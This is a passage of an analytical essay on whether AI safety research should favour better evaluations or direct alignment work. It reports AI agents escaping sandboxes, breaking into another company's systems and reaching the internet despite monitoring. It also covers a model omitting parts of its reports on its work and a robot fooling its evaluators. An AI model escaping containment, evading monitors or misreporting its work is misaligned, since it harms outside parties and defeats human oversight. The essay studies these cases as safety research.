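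The omissions resemble one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1, and in both cases the model was compared with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which without comparable scores for the two models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating why the omissions happen, so the company released the model before it understood the fault.

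Evidence about hacking had a clearer effect. On recently disclosed flaws in V8 and Chrome, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits, and it admits that the new model is less useful than the old one even for security work that it permits. The company also adjusted what the model refuses, another change customers would notice, after early tests showed that jailbreak resistance had got worse.

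### Pauses after real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the pause as a response to an unreleased model's escape from its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it.

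OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The timing helps to separate their effects. The first restrictions came weeks before the Astra results, and OpenAI's September 1 account describes the two-week pause as following the break-in. The Astra results led to an extra requirement, announced in August, to monitor all use of that model with tools. Both may have contributed to the delay of the company's largest planned training run, which restarted on August 28.

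The break-in also revealed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, so some training and testing with tools went unmonitored. Afterward, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

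The new monitoring worked only partly as intended in the next incident. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. It isn't public whether the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute limit to apply. If it was, the response took about five times as long as the limit allowed.

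OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have AI agents attack its research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let the agents escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on October 1. It says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

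One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses, so the pause also helped people outside the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour in July. Having to explain so many incidents would have made it hard for the company to carry on as before, whatever its own view of the risk.

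### Did tests or incidents change more?

In these cases, the incidents stopped more work than the tests did. Bad test results for GPT-6.1 Astra stopped one product. The September incident stopped most work on OpenAI's most capable models, including evaluations, even though it involved a different model and apparently did little damage.

Executives can doubt a test because the model may have recognised the simulation, or because the safeguards that customers get may have been off. These doubts don't apply to a real break-in, and the company can't keep the evidence to itself because the victim knows too. A bad result on an honesty test also mostly concerns one model, whereas an agent that reaches the internet raises the question of what every other agent could do in the same environment.

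Evidence from an incident has the disadvantage of arriving after the harm. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after a break-in at Hugging Face, although it could have monitored all work with tools earlier. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 Singapore Consensus that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. They conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

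A handful of public cases can't show how often developers ignore unfavourable evidence. Suppose developers receive bad test results before 40 launches, act on them 10 times and ignore them 30 times. Developers have good reason to publicise the cases where they acted, so the public hears about 9 of those 10. It hears about only 3 of the other 30, through leaks or outside testers. In the public cases, developers acted on bad results 9 times out of 12, or 75%, but across all 40 launches the figure is 25%.

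The table could also miss cases where evidence mattered. If engineers find a fault early and repair it before anyone sets a launch date, the evidence has been useful but there is no decision to report. The six decisions in the table show that evidence can change what a developer does. We can infer almost nothing from them about how often it does so, and five of the six come from one company in a single unusual half-year.

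### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Developers can also change their rules for responding to evidence. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from May 2025, describes the central commitment of such policies as holding back a model that is too risky until the company has reduced the risk, and notes that the policies are voluntary.

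In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and on roadmaps for safety work.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. If others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to research the most advanced models. This is a serious argument if competitors are close behind and would not stop too. But a company can nearly always claim that a competitor is close behind, and it would be judging its own situation.

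Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, raised another objection in TIME's coverage of the change. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, for example, because a written rule required it when the company couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. Without such a rule, staff who want stricter safeguards have to win the argument again for each model, perhaps on slightly worse evidence each time.

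The change also reduces how much evidence can affect Anthropic's decisions. If tests showed that its safeguards were inadequate for its next model while a rival was a month behind, the old policy would have required a pause. Under the new policy, the same result might lead to better safeguards or a more worrying risk report. But training could continue, so the tests would not affect whether Anthropic paused.

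### What governments can demand

The UK AI Security Institute had no power to delay the launch of GPT-6 Astra. It could only tell OpenAI, and later the public, what it had found.

The European Union has more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

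As of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have made any public decision that used evidence it obtained about a particular model to change what the developer was allowed to do. That isn't surprising, because it has had the power to demand such evidence for only three or four months. The power may already have had effects that are hard to see. A developer that expects questions from the Commission might test more carefully or keep a doubtful model out of Europe, and nobody would record either choice as a government decision.

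Some US states have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't require any of the disclosures OpenAI made in the summer and autumn of 2026.

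## Which aim should get more of the field's effort?

Better tests help most when developers act on the results, while safer systems help most when developers would release whatever they had built. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters.

### A worked decision

A developer has built an AI system and must decide whether to release it. Releasing a safe system gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses 20, and withholding the system gives 0. The chance that the system is unsafe is 10%. Without a test, releasing it has an expected value of

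$$0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$$

This is less than 0, so a careful developer withholds the system. With these payoffs, releasing it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

Now suppose researchers build a test that catches 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The developer releases the system only if it passes.

| Outcome | Chance | Contribution to expected value |
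|---|---|---|
| **Safe and passes** | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
| **Safe but fails** | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0 (withheld) |
| **Unsafe but passes** | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.02 × −20 = −0.40 |
| **Unsafe and fails** | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 (withheld) |

The total is 0.41. Without the test the developer would have withheld the system and got 0, so the value of information is also 0.41. A perfect test would be worth 0.9. The test is useful because it can change the decision. A system that passes has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe (0.02 out of 0.83), which is below the 4.8% limit. One that fails has a 47% chance, which is above it.

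Direct safety work might instead halve the risk to 5%. Release would then be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so the developer would still withhold the system and the improvement alone would gain nothing. With both the improvement and the test, the value is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.655, which is 0.245 more than with the test alone.

Different assumptions about the test or the developer can reverse these results. If the test catches only 40% of unsafe systems but the developer trusts it as much as before, the value is 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = −0.39, which is worse than having no test. The loss comes from the developer's overconfidence in the test, because a developer who knew how weak it was would see that a system that passed still had a 6.9% chance of being unsafe, and would withhold it.

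A developer who releases whatever the result gets −1.1 with or without the test, so the test adds nothing. Halving the risk raises the value to −0.05, a gain of 1.05.

The example leaves out the cost of the research. It also treats withholding as harmless, which would be wrong if a rival then released something worse.

### Does better alignment make releases safer, or only earlier?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues for direct safety work on the grounds that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. If developers can better control what their systems try to do, those systems are more likely to try to do what the developers want. This helps even if nobody reads a report or postpones a launch, so the argument still applies to a developer who will release a system regardless.

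It does assume that most of the danger comes from behaviour the developer didn't intend. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the opposite case the "bad principal problem". A government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance can do more harm with a system that reliably obeys it.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the 2020 survey of research on extinction risk, has a different objection. That year he scored ten areas of AI research on how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave 1 out of 10 both to preference learning, which includes learning from human feedback, and to making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions. He gave 8 each to interpretability and to work on holding AI systems accountable. He called the scores entirely subjective.

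Critch reasoned that companies already have strong commercial motives to make their products reliable, and release them once they are reliable enough. Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot will launch it as soon as bad advice falls to 2 in 1,000 conversations, which its engineers expect to achieve in twelve months. If a better training method gets them there in six, the chatbot is no safer at launch, but the public gets it six months earlier. Critch worried that faster progress on alignment would leave less time to agree on international treaties about AI.

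Christiano replied that developers weigh reliability against other qualities. For example, a company might launch a product once its reliability and speed scores add up to 10, and the current version might score 4 on each. Without the new method, the engineers raise speed to 6 and launch with reliability still at 4. With it, they raise reliability to 6 and leave speed at 4, so the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

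Critch answered that reliability dominates real decisions so strongly that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither he nor Christiano offered data. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known fault in how the model reported its work, which seems closer to Christiano's account, though it is only one case.

Critch's argument also depends on the standard for release staying the same as methods improve. But he also thinks technical work helps most when it anticipates demands that society will make of AI companies and shows that they can be met, because a company can't easily dismiss a requirement as impossible once a solution exists. Better alignment methods could raise the standard for release in the same way. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that most such demands will be for systems with some loosely defined property, such as fairness.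 To train that property into a system and keep it there, developers would need the kinds of research that Critch scored lowest.

Another reply to Critch was that better oversight may need no new AI research. Makers of medical equipment already have to document how they develop and check their products, and a regulator can keep a product off the market if that record isn't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to AI companies.

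An earlier release isn't always worse, either. Critch himself later wrote that he was happy with how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-4, because it helped the public begin to deal with advances in AI. He also argued more generally in that essay that no technical advance is safe by itself, since its effect depends on who uses it and for what.

### The case for halting development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further than Critch. In January 2024, it announced that it was moving from technical research to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It wants governments to halt development of the most advanced systems internationally.

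The argument is that companies may build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to align them, and that such a system could cause human extinction. On this view, adding alignment researchers now wouldn't close the gap in time, so extra effort does the most good if it helps to stop development until the problem is solved. The worked decision gives a similar result if the chance that a system is unsafe is 50%. Halving that chance still leaves release worth −4.25, so whether the developer releases the system at all matters far more.

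Waiting also makes a halt harder, because as powerful AI spreads, more people and organisations can develop advanced systems, and more of them have to agree to a pause. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the institute's governance team, argues that racing leaves developers less able to do the necessary alignment research or notice signs of danger.

Much of the research behind a halt to AI development would be research to help people decide. Governments would want evidence that the danger is real and ways to check that others had stopped too. Alignment research would still matter during a halt, because without it the danger would be the same when development resumed.

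The second step is the weakest because nobody has shown how much alignment research is needed or how much time is left. If the problem turns out to be moderately hard, the resources used to campaign for a halt might have helped solve it. Other critics doubt that rivals would ever stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

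*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could nevertheless lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose a country is certain to win the race if no catastrophe occurs. Racing is better for it than a pause by everyone only if 0.85 times the value of winning exceeds 0.15 times the loss from a catastrophe, so winning must be worth more than about 18% of that loss. A country that might lose has even less reason to race. But this calculation assumes that everyone keeps to the pause, so it doesn't apply to a government that expects its rival to cheat.

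### Anthropic's case for a portfolio

Anthropic based its research portfolio on three scenarios for how hard safety might be.

| Scenario | What direct safety work would do | What evidence about safety would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimistic:** existing techniques are already largely sufficient | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that the systems are safe |
| **Intermediate:** catastrophe is plausible, but a large effort can prevent it | Possibly prevent the catastrophe | Help ensure that the remaining risk is low |
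| **Pessimistic:** safety is essentially unsolvable | Fail, which would itself be a warning | Convince others not to build very advanced AI |

The portfolio is appealing because it avoids a disastrous mistake in any one scenario. A field that did only alignment research would have little to show governments if the pessimistic scenario were true, and one that worked only towards a halt might fail to solve a solvable problem. Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios.

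But the argument doesn't settle how large each part should be, since a 90–10 split and a 50–50 split are both portfolios. Anthropic also admitted that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, which makes it hard to adjust the split as evidence comes in.

Suppose the three scenarios start out equally likely, and current models have a 90% chance of passing a set of safety tests in the optimistic scenario and a 60% chance in the intermediate one. In the pessimistic scenario the chance is also 90%, because the models are still too weak to reveal the problem. Passing the tests then raises the probability of the pessimistic scenario as much as that of the optimistic one, from 33.3% to 37.5%. If real tests are like this, the field would learn more from research that tells those two scenarios apart, such as studies of whether a method keeps working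 as models become more capable.

One drawback of the portfolio is that it speeds up AI development, because Anthropic builds the advanced models it wants to study. The company acknowledged this conflict and said it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

### When partial safety encourages a harmful release

A developer gets most of the profit from a release but may bear only some of the damage. Guest and colleagues argue that this can create a *dangerous valley*, where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

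For example, if the gain in the worked decision stays at 1 and the loss to society at 20, but the developer bears only 5 of that loss, it will release any system whose chance of being unsafe is below 1 in 6, or about 16.7%. Society benefits only if that chance is below 4.8%.

| Chance that the system is unsafe | Value of release to the developer | What the developer does | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
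| **20%** | −0.20 | Withholds | 0 |
| **10%** | 0.40 | Releases | −1.10 |
| **3%** | 0.82 | Releases | 0.37 |

Safety research that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% makes society worse off here, because the developer then releases a system it would have withheld. Research that lowers the risk to 3% is beneficial. The argument therefore holds only if some of the damage falls on others and the research stops before the risk is low enough for release to benefit society. It also fails if the developer would have released the system at 20% anyway, since any reduction then helps.

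Tests can also lead into the valley, because good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision if the person deciding accepts more risk than everyone else would. Suppose the system starts with a 20% risk and the developer uses the test from the worked decision. A system that passes has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe, so the developer releases it, although society's expected result is 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08.

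Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could license risky systems, so that developers could no longer release them without approval. Governments could also limit how many developers are in a position to release such systems, for example by restricting access to very large computing clusters. Guest and colleagues expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if people manage such problems.

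They also warn of a false sense of security, like the one created by the overtrusted test in the worked decision. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. A technique that works on current systems can also make people too confident about later ones. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, it apparently could have used RLHF to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot's behaviour alerted many people to the problem without causing much harm.

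They recommend that governments and charities fund the alignment work that reduces the most risk relative to how much it improves the product. Companies already have reasons to pay for the rest. This advice is about where the next grant should go, and it could be right even if the field needs direct safety work most.

### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

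A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures *enmity*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means ability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and then runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

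$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety (*s* = 1) if this is more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, both teams choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own ability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/2 in the same example, so weaker teams take more risk to compensate. The winner's average ability is 4/3, so the average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. If both teams know both abilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. A lead of 0.25 means a safety level of 0.25, or a 75% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12.

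| What the two teams know | Risk with *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | Risk with *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's ability** | 0% | 50% |
| **Only their own** | 33% | 78% |
| **Both abilities** | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when neither team knows either team's ability. But in the second column, the risk is lower when each team knows both abilities than when it knows only its own, so more information doesn't always increase risk.

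In the model, the teams choose once and can't respond to each other afterwards. They know exactly how much risk their choices create, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster affects all of them equally. Because the model's information is about ability, not danger, it raises a concern about publishing capability results such as METR's time horizons, which could show a company that a rival is close behind. It has little bearing on tests for deception, which would show a company that its own system was riskier than it had thought.

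Later models changed some of these assumptions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states and finds that states compete less when they learn their abilities are far apart, but cut safety to win when they learn they are close. In this model, public information is less dangerous than private information, except in races where a small lead almost decides the winner.

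Information becomes more useful when competitors can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. More development raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends profits for both. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% and its rival made no further progress, the firm would continue while that month's chance of disaster was below 3%. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither develops past the point where the percentage gain in profits equals the chance of disaster. If they find out too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

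Trust matters in this model too, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster information can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first. The problem disappears once information is fast enough.

A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a share of the fastest possible speed of AI development, and disaster becomes possible only when AI gets ahead of it. If the rate of disaster is then a constant *λ* per year, keeping pace with safety is worth at least as much to two evenly matched firms as racing when

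$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

where *α* − *β* is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. Suppose that rate is 30% a year. If safety research advances half as fast as AI could, the disaster rate must be at least 0.15 a year before pacing is the better choice. If it advances 80% as fast, 0.06 is enough. Direct safety work can therefore make restraint easier to agree on, because firms give up less by waiting for it. It doesn't guarantee restraint, since racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

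The model also supports one kind of research that informs decisions, outside evaluation of unreleased AI systems. If a company can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. Outside evaluation might reduce that problem. This conclusion conflicts with the 2013 result because firms in the newer model can respond to what they learn.

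These results are all theoretical, but there is some experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development over safe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But the effect of being behind may depend on the rules of the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when competitors are moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

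Adding teams also generally raised the risk in the 2013 model, except in some cases where teams knew only their own ability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety towards speed.

### The facts on which the positions turn

The next table uses the earlier worked decision with different initial risks. It shows how much society gains from the 80% test, from halving the risk, and from stopping a developer who would otherwise release.

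| Initial risk | Test, if the developer heeds it | Halving the risk, if the developer is careful | Halving the risk, if it releases regardless | Stopping a developer who releases regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | −0.58 |
| **10%** | 0.41 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| **50%** | 0 | 0 | 5.25 | 9.50 |

The difficulty of alignment determines which row applies and whether halving the risk is possible. If the risk is 2%, a halt would forgo a benefit. If it is 50%, even a system that passed the test would be too dangerous to release, and stopping the developer is worth far more than anything else. Much of the disagreement between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and people who favour alignment research is about how hard alignment is. If researchers could reduce a 50% risk to 2% with little effort, the case for a permanent halt would mostly disappear.

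Test reliability matters most in the middle row. With a 10% risk and the same rate of false alarms, a test has to catch at least 59.5% of unsafe systems before a pass justifies release. The best AuditBench tool succeeded in 58% of investigations. Those investigations involved planted behaviours, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that current audits may not be good enough to justify releasing a system this risky.

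Whether decision-makers respond to evidence can reverse the ranking of the two aims. Suppose a share *q* of developers are careful and heed the test, while the rest release regardless. At a 10% risk, the test gains 0.41*q* on average and halving the risk gains 1.05(1 − *q*). If both cost the same, the test is the better investment only when *q* is above about 72%. The real share can't be determined from the public cases, but governments could raise it by letting a regulator block a release after a failed test. The test would then prevent harm even from a developer who would have ignored it.
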